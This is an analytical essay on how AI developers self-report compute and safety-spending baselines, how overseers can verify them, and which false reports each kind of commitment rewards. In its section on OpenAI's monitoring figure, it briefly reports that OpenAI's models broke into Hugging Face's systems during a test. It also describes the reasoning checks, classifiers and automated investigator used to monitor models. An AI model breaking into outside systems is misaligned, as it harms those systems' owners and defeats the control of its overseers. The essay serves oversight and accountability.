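# Self-reported baselines for AI compute and safety spending: incentives, verification and contract design

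## What developers promise and what overseers can see

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish or file figures on how much computing power they have, what they use it for, and how much they spend on making their models safe. Governments, auditors and the public then judge the companies' promises against those figures. Outsiders can estimate some of the figures, but for most they depend on the companies' own records.

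If a developer promises a fifth of its computing power, or compute, to safety research, an overseer (whoever holds the developer to the promise) still needs to know what the fifth is a share of, what period it covers and who measures it. The total could be every chip the company can use, the chips it had on the day of the promise, or only those used for research. The period matters because a busy week of testing before a launch might reach a fifth when the year as a whole does not. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give safety 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, a fifth of the chips it had on the day of the promise is only a twentieth of its stock a year later.

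### Three units for one quantity

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) measures training compute in FLOP, and regulators often set their thresholds in it. Data-centre logs record chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour), while accountants record money.

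The share of compute that goes to safety work depends on the unit used to measure it. For example, a developer might promise its safety team a fifth of its compute and run 1,000 chips around the clock, 800 of a new type and 200 of an old one. Each new chip performs three times as many operations an hour as an old one and costs twice as much to rent. If the safety team gets only the 200 old chips, its share is a fifth in chip-hours, a ninth in money and a thirteenth in FLOP. The developer has then kept its promise in chip-hours but broken it in the other two units, even if its logs are accurate.

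Converting all compute into one standard chip narrows the gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each developer to log the chip-hours of every job, restate them in a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent" (named after a widely used Nvidia chip), and publish its conversion ratios, since these affect the result. The calculation also needs a rule on whether to count idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of compute is idle, so a safety team with 20 percent of the available chip-hours has 21.5 percent of the hours in use.

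Safety spend, the money a developer reports spending on safety, can also rise without any extra work because prices change. Amazon's cloud division raised its price for reserving an H100 for an hour from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026), an essay by the commentator Joan Westenberg. A developer renting its safety team's chips at those prices would pay 15 percent more for the same chip-hours. Its safety spend would rise by a smaller percentage, because that figure also covers staff. Growth rates also depend on what is measured. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, because newer hardware is more efficient.

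Compute figures also differ in which work they cover. People who quote the compute behind a model often mean only the final training run, which produced the released version. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on such runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI reconstructed these amounts from outside the company, using reports of OpenAI's expenses and Epoch AI's own calculations of training costs.

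### Three uses for the same chips

A developer can use a chip to serve customers, for capability research or for safety research. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions or write code, which engineers call inference. Capability research trains stronger models and looks for better methods. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm, and the compute used for it is called safety compute. Chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others. Gan's model starts from a split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. These figures are assumptions chosen for the calculation, not measurements.

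Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company runs its compute as one pool shared by all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split. A shared pool is efficient, but no building or purchase order is specific to safety work, so safety compute can be identified only from how jobs are scheduled and how staff label them.

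Capability and safety compute are hard to define. Dean and Larsen count as capability compute anything that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. A developer that classified jobs by their purpose would count some of that work as safety and report a larger safety share from the same logs. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, the research organisation behind many of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI, expects most research to mix the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them.

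There is a good case that outsiders can readily check the amount of compute, but whether they can check its allocation depends on which uses they want to tell apart. Writers on AI governance often describe compute as easy to check. Sastry and colleagues call it detectable and quantifiable, noting that large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, lists both the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder.

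### Baseline, target and counterfactual

A baseline is the past or projected level from which a promised change is measured. The target is the level or share that the developer promises to reach. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the promise, and nobody can observe it once the promise is in force.

An example shows how the three differ. A developer uses 100 million chip-hours for capability research this year and promises a 20 percent cut for next year. If the baseline is this year's use, the target is 80 million. But if the developer expects to quadruple its compute and the agreement takes its projection of 400 million as the baseline, the target is 320 million. The developer can then more than triple its capability research while reporting a 20 percent cut. If chip deliveries run late and the developer would have used only 300 million even without the promise, it meets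 the target without the promise having reduced its use.

Promises stated as shares of compute raise the same difficulty less obviously. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) measures every rule against "full speed", the path a developer would follow with its usual allocation and no regulation. In its scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so an eighth of next year's compute equals half of this year's. A developer that starts a year late can therefore repeat the full-speed research path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. Whether a promise to cut the research share to an eighth reduces the amount of research depends on how fast total compute grows.

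### What the developer knows and what it does

Economists distinguish hidden information, which one party has and the other does not, from hidden action, which one party takes out of the other's sight. A developer's hidden information includes which training runs it has planned, how many chips it expects, how much safety work it would do without any promise, and what it would cost to do more. Its hidden action is what it runs on its chips after signing the contract.

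The two problems need different remedies. Perfect meters on every chip would deal with much of the hidden action, but they couldn't check the projection of 400 million chip-hours in the example above, because meters record use and the projection describes a plan. An honest forecast, in turn, wouldn't stop a developer from running capability experiments under a safety label. Some disputes involve both problems. When a developer counts a round of model testing toward its safety budget, the overseer may doubt that the tests took as many chip-hours as the developer reported. The overseer may also doubt that the promise led to the tests, since the developer might have tested the model before release anyway.

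Much of the formal work on dividing compute sets these problems aside. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan assumes that the regulator can observe how the developer uses its compute and enforce an allocation, and that the developer has no private objective. These assumptions are reasonable for asking which split would be best, but they don't help a regulator decide whether to believe a reported split. His numerical results also don't show the effect of a promise that only the developer can check.

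### Four forms of commitment

Most promises about compute or safety money take one of four forms, or combine them.

| Form | Example | Figures that decide whether it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Share floor | At least 20 percent of all chip-hours in each quarter go to safety research. | Safety compute and total compute |
| Cut from a baseline | Capability research in 2027 stays 30 percent below its projected level. | The projection and the actual use |
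| Increase over a baseline | Safety compute in 2027 is twice what it was in 2026. | Safety compute in both years |
| Reimbursement or credit | The government repays half of what the developer spends on safety. | Safety spend, and what the developer would have spent unaided |

Share floors have received the most attention. The AI Futures Project gives an example of 25 percent for safety research and 70 percent for outside customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a cut, capability work falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. A promise to cut capability research is therefore separate from a promise to increase safety research, even when a developer makes both together. There is less material on reimbursement. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the ways to influence how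 developers use compute, along with percentage and absolute limits.

The form of a promise also determines what an overseer must be able to see. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares several rules. To verify a complete pause, the overseer needs evidence that no chips are training or improving models. To verify a floor, the overseer must know how the developer classifies its compute. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe requires an assessment of the risk itself, which is far more demanding than a log of chip-hours.

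### Who the overseers are

Overseers normally receive different information, and the public gets what the developer chooses to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish three figures, including their allocation of compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The safety share in that snapshot covered 13 to 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported, and readers cannot tell whether that week was typical.

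Developers can tell regulators more in confidence than they tell the public. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests how to divide facts about a coming training run between the two. For instance, a developer might tell the public that its security is sufficient and give its home government the details. He also points out that developers may regard the expected FLOP of a run as commercially sensitive, since it gives competitors an insight into performance and costs. Secrecy about compute is therefore weak evidence of misreporting, because honest developers also have reasons for it.

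Anthropic's preparations to sell shares show how much a company's public and confidential disclosures can differ. In June 2026 the company announced that it had submitted a confidential filing to the US securities regulator, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Reuters later reported, from a confidential prospectus, expected spending of at least $518 billion over a decade. The public version of 26 October blacked out the total of the company's spending commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch put the infrastructure deals at up to $807 billion. In November Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. These figures cover different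 things and can't meaningfully be subtracted from one another, but for some weeks investors had only estimates of a number that the company knew.

State attorneys general work largely from documents that developers must by law publish or file. Dean and Larsen would first put compute disclosures in one of these documents, the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and then move them into financial filings or a regulation with heavier liability. A company's board can ask for any internal record but usually relies on management to prepare it. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in September 2026, encourages them to appoint an independent committee and an external auditor.

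The AI Futures Project describes five levels of access for auditors: reading only public material, getting answers to a fixed set of questions, having an employee's access to company systems, working inside the company, and measuring compute directly, for example with devices that tap the network. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

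Treaty partners initially distrust each other, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use FLOP thresholds to limit training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

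To apply a rule based only on whether a training run exceeds a certain size, overseers need one FLOP figure for each run. They don't need to know how a company divides its chips. That information became relevant with the debate on "pacing", which means deliberately moderating how fast developers reach new levels of capability.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter did not specify a method. IFP, a think tank in Washington, found the term "pacing" vague and proposed defining it as setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research and giving developers that cross one incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety. Within about a week of the letter, the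 AI Futures Project had added percentages to the idea. By November Dean and Larsen were asking for audited disclosures of compute use, perhaps every two weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how developers allocate compute, including plans that never mention compute. For example, a developer could evade a rule that delays the internal use of new models by running the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so the overseer has to account for all of the developer's chips. This is a persuasive case that overseers need the accounts, but it leaves open whether they can get accurate ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt pacing in the near future, but objects that no one yet knows what the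 word means or how to implement it. He warns that without working mechanisms, policymakers will turn to a flawed version.

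## Figures that AI developers have reported

OpenAI's 2023 pledge helps show what a promise of safety compute can mean in practice, because several people who worked close to it later described what happened. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work, spread over four years. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

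### What a fifth could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Outsiders often interpreted the pledge more generously. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, for example, described it as a promise to use 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power on safety research. As worded, however, the pledge covered only 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's stock of chips has grown since.

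These readings differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its stock tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table gives the units safety would receive each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the current stock every year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
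| A fifth of the July 2023 stock every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 stock every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 percent of the July 2023 stock for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety forty times as much compute as the least generous ones. Even if the team had received a fifth of the July 2023 stock every year, those 20 units would have been 2.2 percent of OpenAI's compute after two years, when the stock had grown from 100 units to 900. With the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the share would be 1.3 percent. The company could therefore have kept its promise while safety shrank to a small part of its work.

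"Secured" is ambiguous too. It could mean only the chips OpenAI could already use, or also those it had ordered. If the company had 100 units running and contracts for another 100, a fifth would be either 20 units or 40.

### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

Kahn spoke anonymously with about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got near 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. The company did not respond to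 Kahn's requests for comment.

This is fairly strong evidence that the team received much less than a fifth. The accounts agree with one another and with what Leike said under his own name. Talking to a reporter was also risky, since OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it (Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never done so). But people close to a disbanded team may well have a grievance, and Kahn's article contains no compute logs and no estimate of the share the team did receive. His sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said access to compute got worse after the board failed to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the problem had existed from the beginning.

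It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it was free to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, a team with 1 percent after ten months was on schedule, and no overseer could have established a breach before that year began in July 2026. By then the team had been gone for two years. It is also unclear whose work should count. Kahn's sources described one team's budget, and including safety work done elsewhere in the company would give a higher figure. Full access to OpenAI's logs would have shown how much compute each team used, but to settle either question an overseer would also have needed a yearly schedule and a list of the work that counted, both agreed in advance.

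### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in the July week that its September snapshot covered. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety work. Aditya Soni of Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

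How conservative this makes the figures depends on how much of the research is mixed. If another 10 percent of research compute served both purposes equally, the opposite rule would have produced a safety share of 16 percent for the same week. The rule Soni describes covers only work that serves both purposes equally, not projects that are mainly about safety but also make models more useful. If Anthropic counts such projects entirely as safety, the 6 percent includes some compute that advanced capability.

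Anthropic also reported that safety takes 12 percent of the compute used in research led by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. If safety takes only 6 percent of compute across all research, agent-led work can account for at most half of research compute. Otherwise, its safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development. That is a share of work, not compute, but if agent-led research also used 26 percent of the compute, safety's share of the remaining research compute would be about 4 percent. A developer that wanted to look good could quote only the 12 percent figure and still be accurate.

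News coverage soon lost these distinctions. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The two numbers are shares of different totals, neither of which includes the compute that serves customers, but a reader would take them as a range for the whole company. Monitoring is also a narrower activity than the research that Infobae lists.

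A single week is a short period for measuring compute use, which can change sharply when a large training run starts or ends. Infobae reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. Safety's share of research compute therefore depends on whether such a run is under way. Suppose research uses 100 units, of which a large run takes 50 and safety takes 6. When the run ends and its chips go to customers, safety's share rises from 6 to 12 percent, although nobody is doing more safety work. A quarterly or yearly average would even out much of this variation.

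### Converting it into a share of all compute

Comparing the 6 percent with a promise stated as a share of all compute requires knowing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. The company doesn't report this directly, but the accounts in its filing for the share sale give some indication. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to provide free access to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use.

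Safety's share of all compute is 6 percent multiplied by the share that goes to research:

- If research gets 66 percent of compute, safety gets 4.0 percent.
- If free access costs nothing, research gets 73 percent and safety gets 4.4 percent.
- If research got all of the compute, safety would get 6 percent, which is therefore the ceiling.

The best estimate is thus about 4 percent, provided that Anthropic classified the work correctly. It rests on three further assumptions, the weakest being that the July week resembled the first half of the year. Compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The investment research firm Sacra puts them at $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than for the first half. About $5 billion of that quarter's compute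 was short-term capacity, for which Anthropic paid higher prices. If it bought much of this capacity for customers, research had a smaller share of compute in July than the accounts for January to June suggest. If research's share was 50 percent, safety's share of all compute would be 3 percent.

The calculation also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute for research as for customers. If customers' chips cost 50 percent more per unit of compute, research's 66 percent of the money would buy about 75 percent of the compute, and safety's share would rise to 4.5 percent. Finally, the accounts and the estimate may use different definitions of research. The $5.93 billion includes the company's internal use of Claude, some of which may be by staff who do no research. If Anthropic left that use out when it calculated the 6 percent, safety's share of all compute is lower than 4 percent.

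The total is more reliable than the split. Sacra reports $18.81 billion for nine months. Subtracting the third quarter from that total leaves $8.95 billion, the figure Tom's Hardware reports for the first half. The total is also $14.4 billion more than the $4.38 billion for the same nine months of 2025, which matches the increase reported in Financial Express. These accounts all derive from Anthropic's filings, so their agreement shows only that they copied the totals correctly. But false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, which gives Anthropic a reason to report the totals accurately.

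Safety's share of all compute can change even if its share of research compute stays constant. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion, or 52 percent. Six percent of that would have been 3.1 percent of all compute. A year later, the same 6 percent would be 4.0 percent of all compute, and Anthropic could report that safety's share had grown by more than a quarter. The whole increase would come from a smaller proportion of compute going to customers.

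These conversions matter when people use the figure in policy work. Gan cites the 6 percent alongside his assumption that safety starts with 5 percent of compute, but his 5 percent is a share of all compute. It amounts to 9 percent of research compute, because his model gives 50 percent of all compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Anthropic's figure is lower than his assumption on either basis. It is also far below the 25 percent floor for safety research in the AI Futures Project's example. A developer at 4 percent would have to raise safety's share about sixfold to reach that floor, unless it changed what it counted.

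### What an outside evaluator could add

Anthropic made its estimate itself, but it says the outside evaluators it plans to embed will monitor key metrics, including those it published in September. Evaluators with access to the records of individual jobs could test the 6 percent figure by drawing a sample of jobs and classifying them without seeing Anthropic's labels. They could also repeat the measurement in weeks that the company hadn't chosen.

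It is less certain what the public would learn from this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to examine how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

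METR examined the speed of research, which is more sensitive and harder to interpret than a percentage of compute. Still, data on how many chips each project receives would reveal a good deal about a developer's plans, so a company could ask for similar redactions. The public might then get a verdict on the safety share from an evaluator it trusts, but not the underlying records. That would be much better than the developer's word alone, but outsiders could not apply a different definition of safety work to the same data.

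### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI said that monitoring the behavior of its most capable models uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, a figure unrelated to the pledge, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had expanded this monitoring after its models broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test. Software now checks the models' step-by-step reasoning, classifiers monitor their internal state, and an automated investigator follows up anything suspicious and can alert staff. A run stops if staff can't clear the alarm within 30 minutes.

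The denominator matters here too. The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools, as well as all inference with the model Astra. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute this represents. If the monitored inference takes 10 percent of total compute, the 20 percent overhead equals 2 percent of the total. If it takes 40 percent, the overhead equals 8 percent. The figure can mislead even for a single monitored training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, alternates between running the model and updating it. If running the model accounts for half of the job's compute, monitoring adds only 10 percent to the job.

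It's debatable whether this overhead should count as safety compute. Under a broad definition it does, because it is used to reduce harm. But it grows in proportion to the activity it monitors. A developer that doubled the number of capability experiments run by its agents would also double its monitoring, and could report the increase as safety compute without starting any new safety research. An overseer who wants more research into controlling AI should therefore ask developers to report monitoring separately.

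For the same reason, one can't rank OpenAI and Anthropic by their figures. Anthropic also checks its agents, screening every action before they carry it out, according to Soni. Suppose that this screening used as much compute, relative to the agents it monitors, as OpenAI's system does, and that those agents used 30 percent of Anthropic's research compute. The screening would then need compute equal to 6 percent of the research total, as much as all the safety work in the July estimate. Including or omitting it would change the reported figure more than most real changes in a company's priorities would.

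Some costly safety measures use no compute. Along with the new monitoring, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Delays like these may hurt a developer more than paying for a year of safety research would, through lost revenue or ground lost to rivals, but they add nothing to safety compute. They can still raise safety's share of compute. If research normally uses 100 units, 6 of them for safety, and a pause leaves 40 of the others idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent during the pause.

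### Counting people instead of chips

Staff numbers are another measure of effort, and outsiders can estimate them without a developer's cooperation. The Mint columnist asked the leading companies how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had an estimated combined workforce of more than 11,000, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent of it.

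Glass.ai's method could overcount or undercount safety staff. The firm included people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), some of whom may do little safety work. It would have missed staff who don't describe their jobs online.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimate was too low but declined to provide their own numbers, which left outsiders with no means of correcting it. xAI did not reply. Anthropic, which objected in the most detail, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the 119 people attributed to it "materially understates" how many spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since an engineer who spends half her time on safety may not have the word in her job title. But staff time is then as hard to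 divide as the compute used for mixed research. If every team does some safety work, a company can defend almost any number, and only a rule for dividing people's time would narrow the range.

Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Financial Express reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent in a year, which implies around 2,000 a year earlier. Glass.ai's 119 people would be 6 percent of the earlier workforce but 2 percent of the later one.

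Even an accurate headcount wouldn't show how much compute safety receives. A small interpretability team can work for months on the compute that a large training run uses in hours, so safety's share of staff may well be higher than its share of compute. The Superalignment team, for example, was short of compute, by its co-leader's account, and an overseer who looked only at staff numbers would have missed that.

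### The figures side by side

The table sets out what each percentage or count refers to and how far anyone outside the company has been able to test it.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Period | Who measured it | Position of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Compute for the Superalignment effort | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | Promise by OpenAI, with no clear metrics according to one source | About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never came close |
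| Anthropic: about 6% | Compute for safety work | Compute for AI research | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics |
| Anthropic: 12% | Compute for safety work led by AI agents | Compute for all research led by AI agents | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Same plan |
| Anthropic: at most 27% | Cost of serving paying customers | Spending on compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware, from Anthropic's accounts | Investors and the securities regulator have the filing |
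| OpenAI: roughly 20% | Compute for monitoring | Inference compute that OpenAI monitors | Announced in August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors |
| Glass.ai: 373 people | Full-time safety staff | More than 11,000 staff at four companies | One snapshot | Glass.ai, from public sources | Three of the companies called it too low and gave no figures |

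## Which false report each kind of commitment rewards

When a payment or penalty depends on a self-reported baseline, a developer can gain by overstating or understating it, depending on how its promise is worded. A developer that has promised to cut capability research has reason to overstate how much it originally planned to do, while one that has promised to expand safety research has reason to understate its past effort.

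### Four promises and one unchanged allocation

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for capability research, 5 for safety and 35 for customers, and plans to do the same next year. It can report meeting all four kinds of commitment without reallocating any compute. Actually meeting them would be expensive, because every unit it gives to safety has another use. In the filing for its share sale, which Gan cites, Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity.

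Suppose the developer promises a share floor of at least 10 percent of its compute for safety, but uses only 5 of its 100 units that way. It can report 10 units out of 100 by relabelling 5 units of capability research as safety work. Or it can report the correct 5 units of safety compute but leave 50 units out of the total, for instance the 35 that serve customers and another 15 in rented data centres. It can also combine smaller versions of both. Relabelling 2 units and leaving out 30 gives 7 units out of 70, which is again 10 percent, and each adjustment is easier to defend than the larger ones.

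If the developer instead promises to keep capability research 20 percent below plan, and truthfully reports a plan of 60 units, it must cut to 48. But if it declares a plan of 75 units, it can keep its promise by using the 60 it was going to use anyway, and accurate chip logs will confirm that it used 60.

A developer that used 5 units of safety compute last year and promises to double it should use 10 this year. If it reports last year's figure as 2.5, it can use 5 again and still appear to have kept the promise. It can do this without forging records, by applying a strict definition of safety work to last year's jobs and a generous one to this year's.

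Under reimbursement, a developer that used 5 units of safety compute can bill the government for 8 and collect money for 3 units it never spent on safety. If the government repays only half the cost, a bill for 10 units would recover the full cost of the 5.

| Promise | Honest response | False report | Baseline that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percent of compute for safety | Move 5 units to safety | 10 units of safety compute, or a total of 50 | No baseline; a high safety figure or a low total pays |
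| Capability research 20 percent below plan | Cut it by 12 units | A plan of 75 units | High |
| Twice as much safety compute as last year | Add 5 units | 2.5 units last year | Low |
| Reimbursement of safety compute | Bill for 5 units | A bill for 8 units | No baseline if the government repays all safety compute; low if it repays only the increase |

The last row depends on what the government has agreed to repay. If it pays only for safety compute beyond what the developer would have used unaided, it owes this developer nothing, since the developer planned to use 5 units anyway. But the developer can collect money for 4 units by claiming that it would otherwise have used only 1.

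Relabelling this year's work helps with every promise in the table. If the developer relabelled 12 units of capability research as safety, capability research would appear to fall from 60 to 48 units and safety to rise from 5 to 17. That would satisfy the floor, the cut and the doubling, and more than triple the bill for reimbursement. Misstating the baseline helps with fewer promises. For example, declaring a plan of 75 units does not help a developer that has promised a floor. An overseer with few auditors should therefore start by checking how the developer classified this year's jobs. The auditors should then look for an inflated plan if the developer promised a cut, or for safety work missing from last year's count if it promised an increase.

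Promises can also create opposing incentives over time. If a developer has promised both to meet a floor on safety compute and to double its reported figure next year, reporting 10 units this year to meet the floor means it must report 20 next year. Overseers can design contracts that use these incentives.

For the same reason, a counting rule that makes one promise harder to keep can make another easier. For example, Anthropic counts evenly mixed work as capability compute, which would make a floor harder to meet. But if the company promised to double its July 2026 share, the rule would lower its baseline, and it could then reach the target by counting mixed work as safety, if it had enough of it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends this, and an overseer could prevent it by requiring the same rule in both years.

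### Overstating the cost of a duty

Developers can also misreport before they have promised anything. Suppose a regulator wants developers to test their models more thoroughly but won't require testing that takes more than 5 units of compute a year. The planned tests would take 4 units. If a developer claims they would take 8, the regulator may halve the required testing. The developer would then use 2 units a year instead of 4.

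Some rules reward understating costs instead of exaggerating them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites the economist Kwerel's argument that firms gain from understating their cleanup costs when they face a charge on pollution, and from overstating them when they face tradable permits. A regulator that thinks cleanup is cheap will expect a low charge to be enough, and one that thinks it is expensive will issue more permits. By the same logic, AI developers would understate the cost of cutting capability research if a government planned to tax that research, and overstate the cost if the government planned to cap the research.

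Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' forecasts of the cost of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American, with later estimates of the actual cost. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within its margin of error or within 25 percent of it. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for 2 and accurate for 5, and the evidence was inconclusive for 6. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution reduction were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. The two US federal agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, overestimated unit costs for 6 rules and underestimated them for 6, so the imbalance came entirely from state and foreign regulators.

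This is only indirect evidence about companies, because the forecasts came from regulators. Harrington and colleagues excluded industry's own forecasts because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons. But regulators get much of their cost data from the firms they regulate, so some of industry's bias may have reached the official figures. An older comparison by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which the study reviews, found that both the environmental agency and industry tended to overestimate capital costs, industry by somewhat more. For sulphur dioxide, early industry estimates were as high as $1,500 a ton, while permits later traded at about $150.

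Several causes of high cost forecasts involve no strategy. Engineers found cheaper methods than anyone expected. Forecasters assumed, for instance, that the equipment that cleans power-station exhaust would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide, and it typically removed about 95 percent. Before a rule is final, a firm has little reason to pay for a study of the cheapest way to comply, so it may quote the price of equipment already on the market. Regulators sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost on purpose, because a rule with an underestimated cost is easier to attack in court. They also soften rules at the last minute without updating the forecast. Firms complain loudly when a regulator underestimates their costs, but nobody has the same reason to correct an overestimate.

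The total can also be wrong because the regulator misjudged how much pollution there was to remove, or because firms didn't comply. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) give both explanations in the published version of the study. For example, after a 1976 rule on coke ovens, the industry spent far less than predicted, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Low spending on an AI safety duty could likewise mean that the duty was cheap to meet or that developers neglected it.

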